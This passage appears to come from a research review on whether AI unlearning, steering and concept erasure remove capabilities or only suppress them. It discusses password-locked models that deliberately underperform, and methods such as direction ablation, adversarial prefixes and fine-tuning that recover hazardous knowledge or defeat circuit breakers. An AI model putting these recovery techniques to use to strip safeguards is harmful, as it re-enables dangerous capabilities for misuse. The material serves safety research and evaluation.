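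Dang and colleagues trained the model toward h₀ + k·v, where v is an ordinary steering direction. This writes the run-time rule h̃ = h + αv into the weights, but applies it only to hazardous text. Comparing the trained version with the same vector applied at run time gives the most direct evidence of what training adds. As described earlier, run-time steering was not selective at any strength. In Mistral-7B, the trained version cut the hazardous-knowledge score on WMDP from 55.7% to 25.0%, which is chance, while MMLU fell from 59.6% to 53.0%.

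A random direction did about as well (25.5% and 53.6%), as it had in Zephyr-7B. The direction has to stay fixed throughout training. Drawing a new random vector at every step made the updates cancel out, and Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%. With a fixed vector, the score fell to 26.5%, and the model's activations on the WMDP questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the original model's.

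Results differed when training deleted a direction instead of adding one. Training Zephyr-7B to delete its truthfulness direction on hazardous text lowered its WMDP score to 32.9%, but deleting a random direction left the score at 50.2%. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has at least a 98.8% chance of being nearly perpendicular to any given direction (a cosine between -0.05 and 0.05), so deleting it removes almost nothing the model uses.

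Training, then, seems to add a learned version of the gate in conditional steering. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may amount to "superficial masking" and not true erasure.

The learned gate can also trigger refusals of harmless inputs. Training a refusal direction into Llama-3-8B on hazardous text raised refusals of harmless everyday instructions from 3.8% to 100%. MMLU fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, because a multiple-choice test gives the model no real opportunity to refuse. Deleting the refusal direction instead lowered WMDP from 58.7% to 38.4%, but it also cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. Judging either model by MMLU and WMDP alone would have missed a serious fault.

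### Undoing the misdirection

If RMU mostly floods later layers with a signal along a few directions, deleting those directions should bring the knowledge back. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, deleted such directions while the model ran, without changing its weights. The RMU model's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions rose to 64.7%, slightly above the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. The weights must therefore still have held essentially all the knowledge the test measures.

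The same kind of edit recovered hazardous knowledge under most of the other protections they tried, though RMU was the most vulnerable. They also found strings of text that revived unlearned knowledge when placed before a question, and concluded that the knowledge "was never removed from the model". A long optimised string can itself contain some of the answers, so recovering knowledge by deleting directions is better evidence that it was still there. Further training on a handful of examples also undid the unlearning.

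Finding such directions normally takes examples of the hidden material. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found them from the weights alone. They subtract each original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one,

ΔW = W_tuned − W_original = Σ_i σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ

and use a standard decomposition to split the difference into separate directions, ranked by size σ_i. The largest ones show where fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. The researchers keep the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer, then delete an activation's component along such a direction while the model runs.

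In an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, this method recovered 76.92% of performance on WMDP-Bio and 38.61% on WMDP-Cyber, with little effect on MMLU. These figures are presumably shares of the performance lost to unlearning, because 38.61% of Zephyr's original cyber score would be well below guessing. Recovery was less complete than Łucki and colleagues', but the method needed no hazardous text to find the directions. It did need the original model, and anyone who has that already has the knowledge, so the method is mainly useful for checking what a developer's unlearning did. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the released weights alone, which ranged from perfect to almost useless at detecting planted behaviours, depending on the model.

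Circuit breaking also failed under attack. Deleting directions and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.08%.

A model fine-tuned to forget *Harry Potter* resisted most. Its training text replaced the facts of the books with obscured versions, and this training acts on the whole network instead of on one layer's activations. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the edits to its knowledge go deeper. That is plausible, but the change may also be spread over more directions than they deleted. When they used the same directions to detect forgotten topics, they flagged 91% of the model's replies to *Harry Potter* questions and under 2% of ordinary conversations. The fine-tuned change evidently becomes active when the books come up, as it would in a model that had learned to avoid discussing them directly.

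## How easily does fine-tuning bring a suppressed capability back?

Anyone who holds the weights can remove a run-time control without any training, so fine-tuning matters mainly as a test of controls that developers have trained into the model. It also matters for hosted services that let customers fine-tune, because the customer's training changes the model even if the operator keeps its system prompt or guidance running. In both situations, suppressed capabilities often return after very little training, sometimes on an unrelated subject.

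If fine-tuning quickly restores a capability, that is evidence the capability was only suppressed, because training can supply only what its examples contain. Four solved programming problems can't teach a model to program, so a model that programs well after fine-tuning on them must have had the ability already. Recovery after fine-tuning on another subject is even stronger evidence, since those examples contain none of the missing material.

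A slow return is harder to interpret, because a defence may obstruct the training without removing anything. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments with unlearning techniques. Almost all of them suppressed the unwanted ability, but retraining typically restored it immediately. The techniques that lasted longest changed the weights that determine whether an MLP neuron switches on. Training adjusts a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its output, and its incoming weights in proportion to how strongly that output responds to the input. Both are zero when the neuron is off, so training can't change its weights, whatever information they still hold. Sondej and colleagues recommend Deeb and Roger's test for finding out whether their method removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover.

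### Unlocking a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied locked models, which imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried to restore the locked models' abilities by fine-tuning them on good answers without the password.

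Fine-tuning on a single example often restored most of the ability when the task called for long answers. For programming, mathematics and finding faults in code, 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise.

The fine-tuning examples did not have to be as good as the hidden ability. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models fell short of their own full ability but still ended up better than Llama 7B, and that extra ability can't have come from the examples.

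Unlocking also spread to other subjects. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the rest, and training on either mathematics or programming restored both. Unlocking usually spread even when each subject had its own password, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. But training on a subject that the lock did not cover had little effect. The training examples therefore seem to undo a general tendency to answer badly, and to work only when they come from a subject where the model has that tendency.

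Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to reward correct answers, not good examples. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did poorly in mathematics because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

These locks may be easier to undo than other kinds of suppression. In a toy task, small models that learned the lock during their original training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it through fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

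### Recovering facts by training on other facts

An unlearned model has no password that could show the knowledge is still there, so Deeb and Roger tested for it by retraining. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and scored it on 157 others that could not be inferred from those 628. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and facts from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text to keep.

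For knowledge from the original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Correcting for guessing lowers this figure only slightly. For example, if the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, an unlearned model with 88% of that accuracy would score 70.4%, which is about 83% of the original's above-chance accuracy.

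Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. At one setting, RMU cut the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep to 25%, yet retraining still brought back most of the dates. Damage to a model's other abilities is therefore not a sign that the unwanted knowledge is gone. The result also counts against the common excuse that unlearning has to be kept weak to protect those other abilities.

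### Retraining on the erased concept

*Erased or Dormant?* applied fine-tuning to image models that had lost ten objects and five artistic styles through ESD or UCE. Its first test used DreamBooth, a popular way of customising an image model, which teaches the model a new subject from a few pictures. Here, the pictures showed the erased concept. The second test reversed ESD, training the model toward the concept instead of away from it:

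ε(x,c*,t) + γ[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,∅,t)]

The concept c might be a church and c* a broader one, such as a building. The parameter γ sets how far to push toward the concept. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | Recovered fraction | After DreamBooth | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
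| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 102% | 47.0 | 63% |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 59% | 58.3 | 74% |

Recovery was cheap. Restoring the cassette player took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD, on a single consumer graphics card.

These results are weaker evidence of suppression than they look, because the fine-tuning in both tests can itself teach the model the concept. DreamBooth was designed to teach models subjects they have never seen. The notation for reversed ESD suggests that its training target came from the original, unerased model, in which case the training could have retaught the concept. The tests also lacked a comparison with a model that had never learned the objects.

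Some of the scores suggest that DreamBooth training added new knowledge rather than only uncovering old knowledge, because they rose well above the original model's. After UCE and DreamBooth, the classifier recognised chain saws in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77.3% for the original model. For Caravaggio's style, similarity to a text description fell from 0.226 to 0.099 after ESD, then rose to 0.971 after DreamBooth, more than four times the original score.

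### Customising a model on an unrelated subject

Many people customise public image models without meaning to restore an erased concept. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects erasure. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. They tested three fine-tuning methods: DreamBooth, a LoRA adapter, and Custom Diffusion, which changes only selected parts of the network.

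For each concept, the table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced it. Co-Erasing uses pictures as well as text to identify the concept, and ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while erasing it. SHACE is the method Li and colleagues propose.

| Method | Guns: before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion | Nudity: before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
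| ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 30 | 32 | 28 | 52 | 83 | 70 | 81 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 25 | 17 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Training on photographs of a dog can't teach a model to draw guns, so that ability must have remained in the weights. The rise from 2% to 24% for ESD is therefore better evidence of suppression than a much larger recovery after training on pictures of guns.

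Erasure weakened further under optimised adversarial prompts. Co-Erasing let through 12% of adversarial prompts for nudity before customisation, 77% after DreamBooth or LoRA, and 54% after Custom Diffusion. Van Gogh's style returned less. The share of ordinary prompts that produced it rose from 2% to 6–10% for ESD and from 32% to 34–42% for Forget-Me-Not.

The effect varies, and some of the changes are too small to mean much. Customisation occasionally strengthened the suppression, as when Custom Diffusion lowered ESD's nudity rate from 44% to 34%. The nudity figures are hard to interpret because the detector counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures, so some of the increase may come from harmless images. The tables omit the original model's scores, so readers can't calculate what fraction of the original capability returned.

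A service that offers fine-tuning would not prevent this kind of recovery by checking customers' training pictures for forbidden content, because four photographs of a dog would pass any such check.

### Why the erasure wears off

Li and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads that fine-tuning tends to leave alone. To find them, they customised the original model on everyday subjects such as cats, backpacks and flowers, and compared each head's output before and after. The first measure was whether the output still pointed in the same main directions:

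similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

The columns of U₀ and U are a head's r main directions before and after customisation. With one direction, the first measure is the square of the cosine of the angle between them, so a head whose direction turned by 30 degrees would score 0.75. The second measure was how much the size of the head's output changed. Stable heads have a high score on the first measure and little change in output size.

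After the researchers customised erased models, the 30 most stable heads produced outputs closer to the original model's than other heads did. They infer that an erasure stored in these heads is fragile because later training brings the heads back toward their original behaviour. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 heads while it erases a concept, so the erasure has to be stored in other weights. Its training target is the ESD formula, applied to a blend of several prompts for the concept.

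SHACE's suppression held up fairly well. Guns appeared for 8% of prompts after 600 steps of DreamBooth, and for 4% after each of two fine-tuning methods that weren't used to choose the heads. The models also learned the new dog about as well as an unerased model did, so SHACE doesn't work by blocking training in general.

However, an experiment that varied which heads to freeze casts doubt on the explanation. The figures are percentages of gun prompts that succeeded before and after DreamBooth.

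| Heads frozen during erasure | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
| 30 most stable | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |
| 30 at random | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |

Freezing any 30 heads prevented most of the recovery on ordinary prompts. Under adversarial prompts, the increase after DreamBooth was also similar for all three choices of heads, at 6 to 10 percentage points. Freezing the stable heads mainly made the erasure stronger to begin with. These results count against the explanation that erasure is fragile because it sits in the stable heads. If that were right, freezing the least stable heads should make erasure more fragile, since the stable ones would have to absorb the change. Limiting which heads the erasure can change seems to make it last, but the reason remains unclear.

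SHACE does not guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone retrains the model on that concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that existing methods of erasing concepts from weights share it.

### Models that never learned the material

Unrelated training can also undo safeguards in language models. O'Brien and colleagues took circuit-broken models and models they had trained from scratch on filtered data, and fine-tuned both on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the filtered models learned nothing about the topic from the same text, the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must already have been in their weights.

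The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing material, whereas several hundred steps or fewer have consistently undone safeguards added after training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The stricter of the two filters had removed only about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training.

Even in this comparison, a rise in score doesn't always mean that a model has learned the facts. A model can get 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they trained filtered models on biology documents written to contain misinformation, scores often still rose. They suspect that the models had learned to guess better.

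Later work found similar resistance when developers limited a model's capabilities during its original training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that it resists adversarial fine-tuning and becomes more effective in larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to designated parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters afterward. This method also resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike conventional unlearning.

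Methods applied to a finished model have improved, but they still seem far behind filtering. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for 100 steps on 100 hazardous-biology examples. A gradient-ascent baseline recovered to 64.5% on WMDP-Bio, while the paper's own method, LOCUS, reached 58.4%. LOCUS slowed the recovery, but its score was still well above what a model would get by always choosing the longest answer. The filtered models withstood 100 times as many steps, though the comparison is only approximate because the studies used different models and training settings.

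One reason for the gap may be that unlearning cannot target a mechanism that is already suppressed. Training identifies which weights to change by tracing how much each contributed to the output, and a suppressed mechanism contributes almost nothing. Sondej and colleagues therefore train a copy of the model to regain the ability, calculate the unlearning changes on the copy and apply them to the original. Their method did 40% better than TAR, an earlier technique also designed to withstand retraining.

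*RepSelect* (2026) reports a related result for harmful tendencies, which Llama-3.1-8B largely suppresses by default. Its unlearning method first elicits a tendency, then targets it. Omitting the first step reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% on two tendencies and a set of factual knowledge, but made no difference on WMDP, where the model's knowledge appears without prompting. If eliciting helps because it exposes what the model suppresses, suppressing a capability first may make it harder to remove later.

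### Copying behaviour into a fresh model

Training a control into the weights usually means training the model to behave as if it lacked a capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether doing this perfectly would remove the capability. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third, randomly initialized model to reproduce the same outputs.

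Next, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and keeping each model's best recovery. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The model that had started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

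The two imitators had learned to produce nearly the same outputs, so the difference between them must have come from their starting weights, and no test of outputs alone could have revealed it. A model can therefore behave like one that never had a capability while keeping most of what it needs to regain it.

The experiment also suggests a way to remove a capability. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce an existing model's outputs. A student that starts with random weights has no hidden knowledge, and it is unlikely to learn what the existing model no longer expresses. Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each resulting model into a fresh student. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Those cases come close to meeting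 the definition of removal, at least for small models and 500 steps of retraining.

Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had been poor. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best of the three methods. The student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning, though still more resistant than the RMU model itself.

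Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise. At α = 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning and took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

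Results on a more realistic model were weaker. For Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP topics, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter before the repair. This slowed relearning, but average MMLU scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning and general ability about as well. They attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since their distillation text amounted to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

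## What do internal probes find in a suppressed model?

The distillation experiments showed that models with nearly the same outputs can differ in what they retain. Researchers can look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact or concept from the activations. Studies of unlearned language models usually find signs in the activations that the supposedly forgotten material is still there. But a probe can also find a concept that the model doesn't use, or one that it never learned.

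### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5, the activation (6, 6) gives a total of 3.4 and a probability of 97%, while (3, 1) gives −2.4 and 8%.

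To test for factual knowledge, *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and records the activation at the last token in every layer. It trains a probe on each layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then uses the layer that does best on a development set. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains a similar probe on 2,000 questions, after filtering out any that share facts with the test. Otherwise, the probe could learn answers from its training data that would then appear to come from the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) takes the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything that might affect the reading.

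A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) deleted information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT, an older language model, one layer at a time. The deletion did the most damage in layer 11, although previous work had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

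*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail either because the information is absent or because it is not linearly accessible. Suppose activations along some direction lie at 0 when a concept is absent. When it is present, they lie at +1 three-quarters of the time and at −3 the rest of the time. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. A probe that first squares the position can detect the concept perfectly.

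Probe results also need a comparison with a model that never learned the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* tested image classifiers that had unlearned one of ten classes. After unlearning with several methods, the classifier never named the forgotten class, but a linear probe could still recognise it. The probe did worst after a method called SCRUB, where it was right 46.0% of the time, close to its accuracy on a network retrained without that class. Presumably the features a network learns for nine classes also help to separate the tenth.

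### What the run-time controls leave readable

For run-time controls, some of the answer follows from where the control acts. Steering at layer 20 changes nothing in layers 1 to 19, because each layer takes its input only from the layers below it. Given the same text, a probe there reads exactly what it read before. (If steering changes the model's reply, the new words do affect the lower layers.) Even at layer 20, adding a fixed vector hides nothing from a linear probe that the tester retrains:

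w·(h + αv) + b = w·h + (b + αw·v)

The vector only shifts the constant, and retraining corrects for that. Later layers are not linear, so some information could be lost there.

Removing a direction does hide some information from linear probes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, v pointed from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The edit leaves only the position at right angles to v, which is 0.4 and −1.2 for the two harmful requests and 1.0 and −1.8 for the two harmless ones. Both pairs average −0.4, so a retrained linear probe has no difference in averages to learn from. But the edit deletes only the component along v, so a probe for the subject of the request could still work.

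Negative guidance combines the network's predictions after they are made, so at any single step it doesn't change the activations that produced them. One of those predictions uses the unwanted concept as its prompt, and a probe should easily find the concept in the activations behind that prediction. In an image model, cutting attention to the word "blood" doesn't change that word's text vector, though a probe on the picture's features might no longer find blood. A system prompt is harder to reason about because its words can influence every later token from the first attention layer onward.

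There is little direct evidence on these four controls. For prompts, the closest results are Takashiro and colleagues' logit-lens readings from models they had specially trained to "forget" on request, and Le and colleagues' comparison of internal directions. Neither study used a trained probe to look for particular facts under an ordinary system prompt. Most studies of suppressed knowledge in activations examine models whose weights were trained to unlearn it, and their findings may not apply to these controls.

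### Hiding a concept from linear probes

Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly when linear probes must fail. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. Here "beat" means a lower average loss, for any convex loss L, including the one that logistic regression uses. One half of the proof takes a single line. For a class label z,

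E[L(w·h + b, z)] ≥ E[L(w·E[h | z] + b, z)]

The inequality holds because replacing the activations in a class with their average can't increase the average of a convex loss. If all the class averages are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so the probe can't do better than that.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

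r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The average activation is μ, and W rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, the edit removes at most one direction, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). On BERT's activations for short biographies, the edit reduced linear prediction of a person's gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

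The guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still help rank examples when the averages are equal. In the example with positions at +1 and −3, a cutoff at 0.5 finds three-quarters of the cases with no false alarms, although training a logistic probe would never find that cutoff. A later layer might also make nonlinear traces of the concept linear again.

For this reason, Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had already changed. In LLaMA-7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on that information. They left narrower concepts for future work, so the result doesn't show that the method could block a topic such as virology.

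They suspected that hiding a concept from every nonlinear probe without doing damage would be intractable unless one knew in detail how the data were generated. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) attempt it anyway in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method, Obliviator, passes activations through a series of small trained networks, each of which reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the concept. The measure is based on correlations between nonlinear functions of the two. With a suitable family of functions, it is zero only if the activations and the concept are independent.

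Akbari and colleagues tested the results with several nonlinear classifiers and reported whichever did best. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for three tasks, the best earlier methods left those classifiers 12 to 14 percentage points above chance at detecting gender or race. Obliviator brought them close to chance. The loss in task performance depended on the model and on whether the method was told which task to protect. With DeepSeek's activations and a specified task, it erased gender with only a mild loss in predicting professions.

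Because Obliviator estimates dependence from a sample, it has no exact guarantee like LEACE's. It also edits the activations after they leave the language model, so it removes nothing from the weights.

### A signal below the threshold

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied suppression in networks small enough to trace completely. Each network compresses 16 numbers into 4 and then reconstructs the original 16. Two of the inputs, A and B, push the hidden state in opposite directions along the same line. After each network had learned to reconstruct its inputs, the researchers kept its first layer fixed and trained it further with a penalty on its output for B.

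The output passes through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If the score for B is 0.5 times B's size plus a bias of −0.6, then at size 1 the score is −0.1 and the output is zero. Raising the bias to −0.1 makes the score 0.4, so B appears in the output again.

Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an input containing B gets a higher output than one without it (0.5 for guessing). In 100 suppressed networks, restoring this one bias to its earlier value raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. Recovery was still incomplete, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected B only 35.5% of the time.

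The signal's survival was expected, since the fixed first layer preserved it by design. But the same test can easily fail or mislead. One alternative to restoring the bias was to output the size of the score and ignore its sign. This also made the output larger, but in the example, B alone would give 0.1 and A alone 1.1. Detection of B fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. A tester who checked only whether the output had come back would have counted this as a success.

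The structure of the network matters too. The table shows average AUROC for 30 networks of each kind.

| Network | Before suppression | Suppressed | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, ReLU | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Extra layer, ReLU | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| One layer, GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU) | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

With an extra layer, restoring the bias barely helped, because the layer before it had also changed. With GELU, suppression shrank the output to about a twentieth of its size but left the ranking almost intact, so there was little lost detection to restore.

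When training could also change the first layer, the bias no longer helped, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A decision-tree probe still reached 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so a weaker signal remained. Adding a little noise to the hidden state reduced the decision-tree probe's score to 0.502.

Much of this weakening came from training the 15 other outputs. Training only those outputs shrank B's contribution to the hidden state from 0.2 to 0.0025, although it never penalised B's output. When the researchers set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2. In a crowded hidden state, B interferes with the other predictions, so training them reduces B's contribution.

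Samanta and colleagues warn against extending their results to language models, whose features may depend on one another in ways that those of their artificial inputs did not. The results therefore don't show that protecting other knowledge helps to delete unwanted knowledge from a language model. Restoring the bias also requires a value saved before the suppression.

### Reading answers from unlearned language models

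*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a language model's activations can contain information that doesn't show in its output. The last layer turns an activation into a score for every possible token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If moving the activation along some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 5 and 4. Information along that direction therefore remains in the activation but can't be seen in the output. The proof shows that information can be hidden this way, but it doesn't show that unlearning hides it this way.

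Researchers probed unlearned models by training a new output layer for each layer of the model, using 80% of the supposedly forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. These probes write out an answer instead of picking from multiple choices. They recovered substantial forgotten material about invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. When asked for the year of a party, one unlearned model answered 2004, but the probe on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005.

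The choice of probe matters a lot for models trained with RMU. Earlier linear probes, scored on multiple-choice questions, found little hazardous knowledge in these models' activations, but the probe that writes answers found considerably more.

These probes are also more capable of supplying answers themselves, because a full output layer in Llama 2 7B has about 131 million adjustable weights. The test questions were separate from the training questions, but with 400 questions about 20 authors, the probe could easily learn about an author from one question and apply it to another. The main results compare the unlearned models with the original, but not with a model that never saw the material.

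Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to defeat the probes as well as to suppress the answers. On the news articles, these models scored 45.3 on factual questions after 75 steps of retraining on some of the forgotten material, compared with 49.5 to 57.1 for other methods. On the invented authors, the new method did no better after retraining than one of the older ones. Making knowledge harder for probes to read may slow its return, but the effect looks modest so far.

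### Unlearning in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about TOFU's invented authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. They then trained the models to say "I don't know" when asked about 1% of these authors. When Qwen both learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on that 1% fell from 93 to about 3.

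The effect sometimes crossed languages. A version of Qwen taught in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The questions seem to activate internal representations shared across languages, even when the model can't express the answer in the language of the question.

Xiang and colleagues looked for where unlearning acted by comparing activations before and after it, rather than by training a probe. For the same question, the activations stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. This fits suppression near the output, but similar activations don't prove that the model is still retrieving the fact, and even unrelated questions produced fairly similar activations.

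They also found that unlearning did not return the activations to those of the base model, which had not been trained on the authors. This comparison is limited because unlearning targeted only 1% of the authors, and the model still knew the other 99%. A model taught about only that 99% would be a fairer comparison.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence. Xiang and colleagues had a copy of the model unlearn a different set of authors and averaged the resulting change in activations over English questions. They then subtracted this direction from the original unlearned model's activations at three consecutive layers. This restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also restored some answers in the other four languages, while random vectors had much smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers built the direction without using the tested authors,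 so it can't have supplied the facts about them.

The percentages are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the steering strength on the same questions they scored. The vector they subtracted was large, at 50% to 80% of the activation's length. They also needed the pre-unlearning model to build it, so the method is better suited to auditing than to attack. The model had learned the facts in recent fine-tuning, and knowledge from its original training may behave differently.

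### Does the pattern of activations predict recovery?

A developer would like to tell from activations alone whether an attack will succeed. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that needs no trained probe. For each question q about a subject, they make a version a with the identifying names replaced, and subtract the activations:

Δv = h(q) − h(a)

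The subtraction should cancel the wording and leave whatever the model associates with the subject. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. One measure averages the differences within each of ten batches, scales each average to length one, and takes the mean squared distance between them. It ranges from 0, when all the directions are the same, to 2.

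In all ten models tested from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the directions for 96 questions about *Harry Potter* were less scattered than those for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors. The average gap was 1.2 on that scale. Knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because TOFU has 20 questions per author, so its questions cover at least five people, while the *Harry Potter* questions concern a single fictional world. Replacing different names could produce different directions even in a model that knew every author.

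Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, and compared the scatter with the success of four kinds of recovery test. More scatter was associated with less recovery from worked examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51). For optimised text and activation steering, the related measures that predicted success correlated positively with it (+0.45 and +0.48). No measure reliably predicted success on the fourth test, which is meant to detect whether a model was trained on particular text.

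Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples succeed only when there is one coherent direction to revive, while a search can exploit many scattered ones, but they haven't tested this. Correlations near 0.5 account for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. The worked examples recovered almost nothing on average under any method, so the measure did best at predicting small differences in the results of an attack that mostly failed.

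## When is suppression enough?

A control that leaves a capability in the weights can still be enough if the people who would misuse the capability can't bypass the control. Whether they can bypass it depends mainly on their access to the model. For some purposes suppression is better than removal, because removal takes the capability away from everyone.

### The case for suppression

An operator can write a system prompt in minutes and change it the same day if it blocks too much. Changing the weights takes longer, and the operator can undo a deletion only by restoring a saved copy.

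Defenders also say that suppression spares unrelated abilities, which is true once the operator switches the control off. While the control is on, the damage varies. Strong steering ruined performance in mathematics and general knowledge, whereas a system prompt that included its rules only when a question was close to a blocked topic did little harm.

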